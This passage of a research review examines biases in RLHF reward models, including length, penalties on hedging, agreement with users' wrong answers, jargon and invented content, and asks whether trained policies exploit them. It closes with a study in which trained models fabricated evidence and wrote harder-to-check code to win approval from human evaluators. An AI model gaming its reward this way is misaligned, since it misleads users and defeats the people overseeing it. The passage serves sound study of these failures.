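Newer tools reduce the dependence on features that people have already thought of:

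- *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that some existing corrections target a single known bias, such as length. It instead trains an encoder to find which attributes a reward model is sensitive to, and these include confidence as well as length.
- *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers. After filtering and grouping them, it arrived at six candidate ways of exploiting the model, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and quantified uncertainty.
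- *BiasScope* (2026) searches for biases in language models used as judges. It alters answers using known biases, asks the judge to explain its mistakes, and has another model look for new biases in the explanations.

Quantified uncertainty is in the second list, which complicates the claim that reward models simply favour confidence. An answer that gives a 70% probability admits uncertainty, but it can also sound more expert than one that just says "probably". A study that only counted hedging words could get the direction of the bias wrong.

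These tools keep finding new candidate biases, which suggests that the list of known biases is incomplete. But the methods that rely on written explanations can only find biases that a language model can describe. The tools also test reward models and judges, not trained policies.

The list of known exploited features favors those that are easy to measure, but this doesn't tell us how many are missing. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many features they had tested and how many of those were not exploited. Studies that find no exploitation are less likely to be published, so the share of tested features that are exploited could even be lower than the known cases suggest.

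### How much one known case should change the estimate

Suppose reward models are generally shallow, meaning they reward several easy cues strongly enough for policies to exploit them. Length exploitation is then almost certain, say 95% likely. If reward models are not generally shallow, length could still be their only flaw, so length exploitation might be 50% likely. Length exploitation is therefore 1.9 times as likely if reward models are generally shallow as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, a reader who began with even odds that they are should now think it 66% likely.

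The result depends heavily on how likely length exploitation would be as a lone flaw. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Chance of length exploitation if reward models are not generally shallow | Reader who began at 20% | Reader who began at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 50% | 32% | 66% |
| 80% | 23% | 54% |

The bottom row applies to someone who thinks length is unusually easy to exploit, for instance because a policy can always write more. That person should barely change their mind. Much of the disagreement about what length exploitation implies is about this number.

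Another reason for caution is that researchers studied length because they had already noticed answers getting longer. If lists or capital letters had grown instead, the same argument would now start from them. Suppose reward models are not generally shallow, but each of five easily counted features still has an independent 20% chance of being exploited. The chance that at least one is exploited is then 67%. Finding one exploited feature is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if reward models are generally shallow, and the reader who began at 50% should move to 60%. So although the focus on easily measured features makes the lack of reports about other features less reassuring, it also makes the discovery of one exploited feature weaker evidence that reward models are generally shallow.

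Length exploitation is stronger evidence that some hidden feature is exploited than that any particular one is. For example, assume there are ten hard-to-count features, each with an independent 30% chance of being exploited if reward models are generally shallow and a 2% chance if they are not. If a reader's probability that reward models are generally shallow rises from 50% to 66%, the probability that at least one of the ten features is exploited rises from 58% to 70%. The probability for any particular feature, such as confidence, rises only from 16% to 20%. If exploited features tend to occur together, the probability that at least one is exploited is lower, because the same total risk is concentrated in fewer cases.

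Length exploitation says even less about how strongly another feature is exploited. Return to the two-feature example, and suppose a researcher knows that length drifted by 0.38 and that its correlation with confidence is −0.4, but doesn't know the reward model's weights. At least three explanations fit:

| Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Length drift | Confidence drift |
|---|---|---|---|
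| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

In the first row, length is the only feature the reward model favours, and training makes the policy less confident. In the last row, the policy's confidence rises almost as much as the length of its responses. A researcher cannot distinguish these two cases by measuring length alone, however precisely.

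## The case that length is a special case

The opposing view is that length is a special case. Length varies a lot between answers, a policy can easily increase it, and longer answers are often better. Some of the evidence is also correlational, and correlations can overstate how much length matters to a reward model. No single paper seems to make this whole case, but several make parts of it.

### Length is easy to change

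Suppose the score rises by $w$ points for each unit of a feature, and the feature is unrelated to everything else in the score. The approximate drift formula then becomes:

$$\text{drift} \approx \frac{w\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(f)}{\beta}$$

Suppose length and confidence are each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward model adds one point for going from 0 to 1 on either. Suppose also that among answers to the same prompt, length has a standard deviation of 0.2 but confidence only 0.05, because the policy sounds about equally sure each time it answers a given question. With $\beta = 0.2$, length drifts by 0.2 and confidence by about 0.0125, so length drifts sixteen times as far even though the reward model weights both equally.

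A policy can also lengthen its answers without writing anything improbable under the reference policy, because it only has to stop less often. Suppose the reference policy ends its answer after each sentence with probability 1/4, so that its answers average four sentences. If the trained policy writes the same kind of sentences but stops with probability 1/8, its answers average eight. The KL divergence between the two is:

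$$\ln\frac{1/8}{1/4} + 7\,\ln\frac{7/8}{3/4} \approx 0.39$$

At the penalty weight of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, doubling the length of every answer would reduce the reward by about 0.015 points. Their WebGPT policy gained 0.82 points while its answers more than doubled in length.

This explains why length might drift further than tone, but not why tone wouldn't drift at all. Some changes in tone require about as little KL divergence as the change in length. For example, a policy that hedged in 80% of its answers could cut that to 40% with a divergence of 0.38, provided that it made only one choice per answer about whether to hedge. Persuasiveness may depend on many choices throughout an answer and so require more divergence to change.

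A policy that can't make its responses much longer may raise its score in other ways. This may have happened on Stack, where about half of the reward gain didn't come from length. A small drift in tone could also do more harm than a large drift in length, as in the egg example.

### Longer answers often contain more information

If longer answers tell people more, part of what looks like exploitation is improvement. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split the quality of an answer, as a judge sees it, into two parts:

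$$Q(y\mid x) \;\propto\; D(y\mid x) + H(y\mid x)$$

Here $D$ is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and politeness, but not on length. $H$ is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt. On this account, length helps an answer win only by adding information.

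To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts in several styles and then judge each version against its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and these answers won less than half the time. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. A judge that rewarded only length would have preferred both. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. Human judges largely agreed, choosing the detailed answers 62% of the time and the concise ones 11%.

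However, the split into desirability and information mass is an assumption, and entropy doesn't measure usefulness. A paragraph about an irrelevant topic can be hard to predict and therefore high in information mass. GPT-4 also sometimes rated longer answers higher when people didn't. In one example, it chose a long-winded answer about whether a tweet was offensive, while people chose a shorter one.

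Hu and colleagues also scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten reward models, and the detailed answers received the highest average scores. They describe this as length bias, but they also say the detailed answers contained more information, so either length or information could explain the result.

If length is sometimes useful, a reward model that ignores it will make mistakes. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, compared four reward models trained on WebGPT:

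- The standard model had no correction for length.
- The balanced model used data balanced by length.
- ODIN, an earlier method, learned separate scores for length and quality, then discarded the length score.
- The adaptive model, their own, kept both scores and used the prompt to decide how much length should count.

The table gives each reward model's overall accuracy, its error rates on two kinds of comparison, and the average length in tokens of answers from a policy trained against it.

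| | Accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer answer | Errors when people preferred the shorter answer | Policy's average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Bu and colleagues call a comparison "length-sensitive" based only on whether people preferred the longer answer. A rule that always picked the longer answer would therefore get all of these comparisons right and all the others wrong. Any reward model that stops favouring length will do worse on the length-sensitive comparisons and better on the rest, even if nobody cared about length, so this pattern doesn't support their conclusion that removing length bias hurts where length has a legitimate role.

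The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence. Both methods that removed length lowered accuracy by three to four points, so length must have helped predict people's choices in a way the reward models couldn't replace. Longer answers may have been better, or the annotators may have had a length bias themselves. Accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities, because it is measured against the annotators' choices.

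The results for the trained policies were similar. On length-sensitive prompts, the standard policy beat the balanced one in 56% of GPT-4o's comparisons, lost in 20% and tied in the rest. Across all prompts, the adaptive policy beat the standard one by 37% to 28% with somewhat shorter answers, so at least some of the standard policy's extra length was unnecessary. The adaptive reward model's small lead in accuracy was less robust, since it disappeared on Stack and with two other base models.

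Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that much of the extra length can be useless. The policy they trained against a corrected reward model wrote answers about half as long as those from the policy trained against the uncorrected one. Yet it beat a Llama 2 model 33% of the time, compared with 28% for the other policy, without any adjustment for length. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra training data, which also trained the reward model to give lower scores to answers with worse content.

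A confident tone and list formatting can also be signs of a better answer, so this argument doesn't distinguish length from them.

### Correlation can exaggerate the effect of length

The longer answers on WebGPT may also have been tidier or better written, so the 0.72 correlation between length and reward may overstate the effect of length itself.

An obvious test is to have a language model lengthen an answer and see whether the score rises. But language models tend to change other things at the same time, such as fixing typos and tidying the formatting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting each answer twice:

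1. Take an answer and label it as long or short.
2. Ask a language model (they used GPT-4o) to make a long answer shorter or a short answer longer, and to change nothing else.
3. Ask it to change the length of the rewrite back again.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the shorter one's score from the longer one's. Ignore the original answer's score.
5. Average the differences over many answers.

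Because GPT-4o wrote both of the texts being compared, its incidental improvements should mostly cancel out.

One of their examples is a short, untidy answer about the advantages of solid-state drives, which a reward model scored at 0.134. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.174, so length added 0.040 if nothing else relevant changed. But when GPT-4o shortened that version again, the score fell only to 0.163. By this estimate, length added about 0.01, and about three quarters of the original increase came from something else GPT-4o had changed.

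The paper prints eight randomly chosen examples of this kind. The average estimated effect of length across them is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with a double rewrite. Eight examples prove very little, but the full results for three reward models also show much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers does. Reber and colleagues say that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of such comparisons.

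They also tested the method in a case where they knew the right answer. They added typos only to the film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its score, and the double-rewrite estimate of that effect stayed near zero however many typos they added. The simple comparison and the single rewrite both wrongly suggested that starting with a vowel lowered the score.

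The method assumes that the language model's incidental changes don't depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening the answer, and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the answer's length. The first assumption is doubtful here because shortening an answer removes details, and GPT-4o then lengthens the short version without access to those details. It may add filler instead, so the estimate could be closer to the value of padding than to the value of a fuller answer.

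Even if the estimate is right, the effect of length is smaller but not zero. Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote answers twice, and their reward models still preferred the longer version 60% of the time. Correlation can also make an effect look too small. Reber and colleagues found that the simple comparison underestimated how much reward models respond to positive sentiment. That is worrying for the study of tone, which is closer to sentiment than to length.

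It is also hard to infer what the policy will do from how much the reward model rewards length itself. Because drift depends on covariance, training will make answers longer whenever longer answers score higher, even if length itself earns nothing. The policy has improved if those answers score higher because they contain more information, but if they score higher because they contain more jargon or look more polished, the added length is a visible by-product of exploiting a less visible feature. A finding that reward models give little weight to length itself could therefore strengthen the case for hidden exploitation.

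### The best-known flaw may be the largest

Researchers are likely to notice the biggest problem first, so its size is a poor guide to the size of the others. Suppose ten features drift by amounts drawn at random from an exponential distribution with an average of one unit. The largest drift will average

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{10} \approx 2.93$$

units, while the other nine will average 0.79 each. Anyone who treated the largest as typical would overestimate the others almost fourfold. On the other hand, those nine drifts add up to 7.07 units, more than twice the largest. It is possible to overestimate every hidden flaw and still underestimate their combined effect.

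Length also may not be the largest flaw. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, much more often than they preferred the longer version, although people mostly preferred lists too. The reward models disagreed with people most about jargon and vagueness, contradicting the majority of human judges more than half of the time on each.

These comparisons are rough because the results depend on how heavily the rewrites amplified each feature, and there is no obvious way to decide how many technical terms equal forty extra words. Still, the comparisons give little reason to assume that the other flaws are smaller than the length bias.

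### Developers can correct the flaws they know about

Some developers have responded to length bias by training reward models that penalise verbosity, and they could do the same for other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra comparisons in which the losing answer contained more of an unwanted feature. The models' rate of disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, and their performance on a general benchmark barely changed. Disagreement rose by 4 or 5 points for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models hadn't favoured more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

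Corrections can also look more successful than they are. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that adjusts a trained reward model's scores for length. The method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when they pooled answers to many AlpacaEval prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them this new correlation was stronger than the original one. A policy learns from differences between answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure was misleading.

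Reber and colleagues report something similar for a reward model designed to have less length bias. They estimate that the model improved less than a simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

A more basic limitation is that these corrections only work on features somebody has named. To produce comparisons that penalise jargon, a researcher has to write an instruction asking for more jargon, and double rewriting also needs an instruction. A reward model corrected for named features may therefore still reward unnamed ones, and suppressing a named feature may increase the pressure to exploit the others.

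### Two predictions

If length is a special case, most of the improvement in win rates should remain when judges compare answers of similar length. The evidence so far fits this prediction fairly well. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of the TÜLU 2 model before and after DPO, and between 68% and 84% of the gain remained when they matched the answers by length. However, a judge that favours a confident tone could produce the same result.

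If length is a special case, training should also have little effect on a policy's tone. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, with one small model and one reward model, stated confidence was still 0.80 after standard training. Adding a length penalty reduced the average answer from 204 tokens to 170 and raised stated confidence to 0.84. That rise is small, but the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41% at the same time. Defenders of the special-case view can fairly point out that confidence didn't change until the researchers interfered with length, though developers who penalise length interfere in the same way.

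## Do reward models favour confidence, agreement and persuasive tone?

Training against a reward model pushes a policy towards a confident tone only if confident answers tend to score higher. Researchers can check this without training a policy by changing an answer's tone, keeping its content the same and comparing the two scores. The results are fairly consistent across studies for confidence, but more mixed for agreement and expert-sounding prose, where a few show the opposite effect.

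### Confidence as a number

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They added a confidence rating from 0 to 10 to the end of each answer and explained the scale in the prompt. They chose high ratings at random from 7 to 10 and low ratings at random from 0 to 3. For example, a sensible explanation of how to detail a car ended with a confidence rating of 2.

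They then made three comparisons:

- the better answer with a high rating against the same answer with a low rating
- the worse answer with a high rating against the same answer with a low rating
- the better answer with a low rating against the worse answer with a high rating

In the first two, the reward models consistently preferred the high rating. In the third, they chose the worse answer much more often than when neither answer had a rating.

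The first result isn't a flaw, because a reward model that recognises a good answer should prefer the confident version. The second is a flaw, but perhaps a milder one than it sounds, because some of the worse answers in RewardBench pairs, such as the car answer, aren't wrong, and high confidence in a decent answer isn't a serious error.

The test is also artificial, since few people end their answers with a numerical confidence rating. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction that explained the scale, the bias weakened but remained. But they note that the comparisons used to train reward models rarely contain such ratings, so annotators can't have taught the models much about them directly. The preference probably carried over from something else, such as the wording of the answers that annotators liked or the text the underlying language model learned from. If so, a reward model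 can be biased towards a feature that hardly appears in its comparison data, and inspecting the data would not reveal the bias.

Leng and colleagues corrected the problem once they knew about it. They fine-tuned a reward model on extra comparisons that favoured high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. Afterwards, the model preferred low confidence ratings on worse answers, and it distinguished better answers from worse ones about as well as before.

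*One Bias After Another* reports a similar test on five reward models, with confidence rated as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of with numbers. The correlation between the rating a reward model preferred on a question and whether it had picked the right answer to that question ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. Even at the top of that range, the preferred rating is a poor guide to whether the reward model picked correctly.

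### Hedging in ordinary sentences

Answers convey confidence mostly through their wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how such wording affects the scores of an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa. The questions asked for the capitals of countries, and the responses were only the opening phrases of answers, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones ("I'm 100% certain it's") 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

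This reward model scored emphatic openings well below plain ones, and hedged openings lower still. If each opening received the average score for its type, the Bradley-Terry formula would give a plain opening a 96% chance of beating an emphatic one and a 99.7% chance of beating a hedged one.

Rewarding emphasis and penalising hedges may affect readers in similar ways. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult trivia questions with the beginning of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and about as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A policy that only stopped hedging would therefore sound roughly as sure to these readers as one that claimed to be certain.

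Zhou and colleagues also looked at four datasets used to train the DeBERTa reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The researchers did not compare texts of equal accuracy, so this preference may not have been a bias. As with length, though, a slight preference in the data accompanied a large difference in the reward model's scores.

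*One Bias After Another* used complete answers, which are less odd to score than opening phrases alone. The answers were to multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The direct version was "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The five reward models were the same DeBERTa model, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led a major reward-model benchmark when the paper came out.

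The first column of the table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not. The other two columns are simple averages over the four datasets.

| | Accuracy lost | Hedged and right beats direct and wrong | Hedged and wrong beats direct and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% | 34% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 5% |
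| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 46% | 5% |

The average loss is 22.6 points. The middle column shows the reward models' accuracy in choosing between a hedged right answer and a confident wrong one, like the last two egg answers. Three of the reward models did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, and the other two did barely better.

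When both answers are wrong, the hedged one is less misleading, but the reward models usually preferred the direct one. The only exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged answer 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a dataset of questions with believable wrong answers.

The penalty for less direct answers depends only a little on whether the reward model can tell right from wrong, even though preferring directness is less justified when it can't. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 100% of the time, both on questions it had ranked correctly and on questions it had ranked wrongly. On PlausibleQA, it did so on 99% of the questions it had ranked correctly and 87% of those it had ranked wrongly.

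Scoring bare phrases rather than complete answers seems to have exaggerated DeBERTa's bias against hedging. The average scores that Zhou and colleagues reported for phrases imply that it would prefer a plain opening to a hedged one almost every time. With complete answers, it preferred the direct version of a correct answer between 64% and 79% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly, and between 49% and 61% on the others. DeBERTa's small loss of accuracy also calls for caution, because it was close to guessing on these questions even without hedges and had little accuracy to lose.

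Hedging was a fairly simple feature inside the reward models. The researchers computed the difference between the average internal activations for hedged and direct answers, then removed that direction from the reward model's calculations. The accuracy lost by hedging a correct answer then fell to less than two points in every model, and in two of them hedging slightly improved accuracy. Average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1%. The same kind of correction worked for length. The two features appear to be about equally easy to find and remove in a reward model, although hedging may be much harder than length to measure in a policy's answers.

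### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sharma and colleagues found that reward models often preferred answers that agreed with the user over correct ones. *One Bias After Another* later checked whether this still held. For each reward model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and recorded how often the reward model favoured that answer.

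| | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

Since the reward models had already ranked these questions correctly, the first column should be zero and the second 100%.

Agreement can't explain the shortfall in the second column, where Skywork-Llama-8B abandoned a correct answer in 11% of cases after the user endorsed it. Adding any suggestion seems to disturb the scores, perhaps because some of the original rankings were close. The same instability may explain part of the first column, and DeBERTa's two columns are so similar that it is hard to say the model responds to agreement at all. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the clearest case of favouring agreement, since it favoured the user's wrong answer 58% of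 the time but almost never abandoned a correct answer that the user had endorsed.

It isn't clear what these reward models are responding to. They may have learned that people like agreement, that good answers tend to repeat material from the prompt, or that what users say is usually true. Any of these would push a policy trained on the scores in the same direction, but the remedies would differ.

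By removing a single internal direction, the researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or making something else worse. This is understandable, because agreeing with the user is correct whenever the user is right.

By contrast, Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models, trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, chose the more sycophantic of two answers about as often as people did, or slightly less. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and had GPT-4o write a more and a less sycophantic answer to each. One of their examples of a sycophantic answer begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

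These reward models still disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 41% of the pairs, but they chose the flattering answer at a similar rate to people. The disagreement is mostly not evidence of bias, which would appear as a difference between those rates. If people and a reward model each choose the flattering answer half of the time, independently, they will disagree on half of the pairs even though neither favours flattery more than the other.

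The two studies can both be right because they measured different things under the same name. On a question of taste, an answer can agree with the user without saying anything false, whereas in the multiple-choice test, agreeing means giving up the answer that the reward model had ranked first. A reward model can give compliments no extra credit and still favour answers that repeat a user's factual errors, and favouring those errors is probably more harmful than favouring compliments.

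When used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the sycophantic answers 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred them about 50% of the time. A developer who replaces human annotators with such judges could therefore pass on a bias that the annotators didn't have.

### Prose that sounds expert

Persuasiveness is the hardest of the three to test, because a text can persuade through the order of its points, its examples or its authoritative tone. The closest controlled tests concern jargon and vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example of jargon in which "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis" replace plain references to blood pressure and body weight. Their example of a vague answer says that exercise "supports health", while the specific version explains how it lowers the risk of diabetes.

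For each of their five features, the researchers showed people 100 pairs of answers, collected three judgements per pair and took the majority. Across all five, the reward models' choices conflicted with the majority 39.4% of the time. The rate was only about 15% for lists, but it was above half for jargon and vagueness, where random choices would have matched the majority more often.

The training data tilt only slightly towards jargon. When just one of two answers used it, annotators picked that answer 54.4% of the time. The tilt towards lists, described earlier, was much larger, yet the reward models' preferences on lists mostly matched those of the people in the study. The size of a tilt in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a reward model will depart from human judgement, because a strong tilt may reflect a real human preference and a weak one may still lead the model to favour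 a feature that people don't prefer.

However, jargon and vagueness may not be good stand-ins for persuasiveness. The human judges chose jargon much less often than the reward models did, so the reward models were favouring writing that had failed to impress readers. This is a flaw, but a different one from rewarding whatever persuades people.

The readers in this test had an advantage over ordinary users because they saw both versions side by side and had to justify their choice in writing. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers. Someone who saw only the version with "hemodynamic homeostasis" might have found it impressive. The vagueness test is even narrower because it used questions about language-processing research, where a vague answer is clearly bad. Its result may not carry over to a casual question about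 exercise.

These experiments also do not test the most worrying kind of persuasiveness, where an answer makes a false claim convincing through a clear structure and a well-chosen example, without jargon or vagueness. To measure whether reward models favour such persuasiveness, researchers would need pairs of answers that are equally accurate but differ in how readily people believe them, and they would need human readers to establish that difference.

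### Searching without a fixed list

All these tests began with a bias that a researcher already suspected. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, instead had a language model propose possible biases in plain words and refine them over repeated rounds. This worked better than generating a large batch at once and keeping the best.

The search found both known biases and new ones. Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often mistakenly favoured answers with redundant spacing and answers with invented content, neither of which is usually listed as a style bias. The spacing bias is probably harmless to users, but the bias towards invented content is serious. A reward model that can't check a claim may treat a made-up detail as information, and a policy could learn to supply such details.

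The finding about invented content is in some tension with the preference for vagueness that Bharadwaj and colleagues reported in models trained on earlier Skywork data. A policy that became vaguer would make fewer checkable claims, while one that invented details might make more. The two groups tested different reward models on different prompts, so both results may be correct. But someone predicting one bias from the other could easily have got the direction wrong.

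Wang and colleagues also planted artificial biases to see how many the search would recover. This is a useful check because the planted biases are known in advance. But somebody had to think of and describe each one, so recovering them is weaker evidence that the search can find biases nobody has thought of.

Such searches also need a way to judge which preferences are mistakes. If the judge is a second language model, the search can't find any preference that the judge shares with the reward model. It would probably miss a preference for flattery, since judge models strongly prefer flattery. Human judges would help with flattery, but the search would still miss preferences that the reward model correctly learned from people, including a preference for answers that are persuasive but wrong.

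*One Bias After Another* found another kind of bias, which a search for biases described in words would probably miss. The researchers calculated how probable an answer was under each of ten language models, then subtracted the median for the other models. A high value means the answer resembles one model's writing more than the others'. They compared these values with the scores that the five reward models gave to 4,800 answers written by 24 language models.

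The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute size, but every reward model had correlations of between 0.2 and 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of some language model. Readers could not count this stylistic feature, and few could describe it. These correlations are less clearly a bias than the hedging penalty, because the researchers did not hold quality fixed, and answers that resemble a stronger model's writing may be better.

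### Reward models that penalise verbosity

Among the five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, favouring length does not reliably go with favouring a confident tone, as it should if reward models shared one general weakness for shallow cues. To test length, the paper took one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and used a language model to expand the correct one from an average of 171 words to 477. It then measured how often the reward models scored the original and expanded versions above the incorrect solution, which averaged 184 words. The last column repeats the hedging results from the multiple-choice questions.

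| | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Change from extra length, in points | Change from hedging, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | −9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | −22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | −27.1 |

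DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, identified the correct solution no better than chance unless that solution was also much longer. The four newer models penalised the extra length. AllenAI's model penalised it so heavily that it scored a long correct solution above an incorrect one only slightly more than half of the time. The developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Some of the penalty may be justified, since the small language model that expanded the solutions could have introduced errors or clutter.

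Even so, a policy trained against one of the newer models might not write less. Skywork-Llama-8B still tends to score longer answers higher among ordinary answers in RewardBench2 (the correlation of 0.27 reported earlier), and a policy's drift depends more on that overall tendency than on the effect of padding alone.

Hedging lowered the score in every row of the table. A penalty for extra words can't explain this. The hedge added seven words and lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's score by 27 points, while about 300 extra words in a mathematics solution lowered it by 7.5. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different kinds of question, but the gap is very large.

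Five reward models, three of them from one family, are too few to show that less length bias goes with a heavier penalty on hedging. DeBERTa's low accuracy also makes its row hard to compare with the others. The table does show that a developer can eliminate or even reverse a reward model's bias toward padding and still leave a severe penalty on hedging, so passing a test for length bias doesn't rule out a bias toward confidence.

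Length is a poor predictor of which other biases a particular reward model has, or of their direction, which weakens the argument from length. But the tests above support its conclusion without relying on any analogy with length. Reward models favoured high confidence ratings, unhedged wording, agreement with wrong answers, jargon and vagueness. They did not favour emphatic wording in the tests that included it, and they did not favour flattery more than people did. Five out of seven is a high proportion, but researchers test the features they already suspect, so the proportion among all features of tone is probably lower.

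Of these biases, the penalty on hedging looks easiest for a policy to exploit. All five reward models had it, it often outweighed the difference between a right answer and a wrong one, and a policy can drop a hedge by changing a few words at the start of an answer. The bias towards agreeing with wrong suggestions can affect training only on prompts where the user makes one, and only if the reference policy sometimes agrees.

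## Do trained models exploit these features?

Reward models penalise hedging and often side with users who are wrong, but these biases only affect users if trained policies pick them up. To show that a policy exploits a feature, a study has to meet four criteria:

1. It compares the policy's answers before and after training.
2. The feature rises.
3. The quality of the answers does not rise to match.
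4. A control ties the rise to the reward.

The best control is a second run with the same starting model, prompts and algorithm but a different reward. Without one, the choice of training prompts or a mistake in the code could explain a rise in a feature just as well as the reward could.

Length met all four criteria in the Stack experiment by Singhal and colleagues. Balancing the reward model's training data by length reversed the growth in answer length without making the answers worse. The evidence for other features is less clear.

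### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known right answers. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average).

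For the passages, the researchers trained one policy against a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on such arguments. They trained another against a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programs, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model, so the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset. They chose this because people in a pilot had checked programs with two or three simple tests.

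The researchers then paid 45 people to judge answers without telling them which model wrote each one. Experienced readers had three minutes for each passage, and engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. In the table, approval is the share of all answers that evaluators judged correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they judged correct, counting only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

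| | Passages, task-specific reward model | Passages, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators would have made fewer errors by tossing a coin.

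The starting models often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained models invented evidence that looked relevant. In one example, a trained model supported its answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read than the starting model's. One of its incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the tests in the dataset. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the dataset's tests.

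As a control, the researchers trained policies on correctness itself. These policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The study therefore seemed to meet all four criteria.

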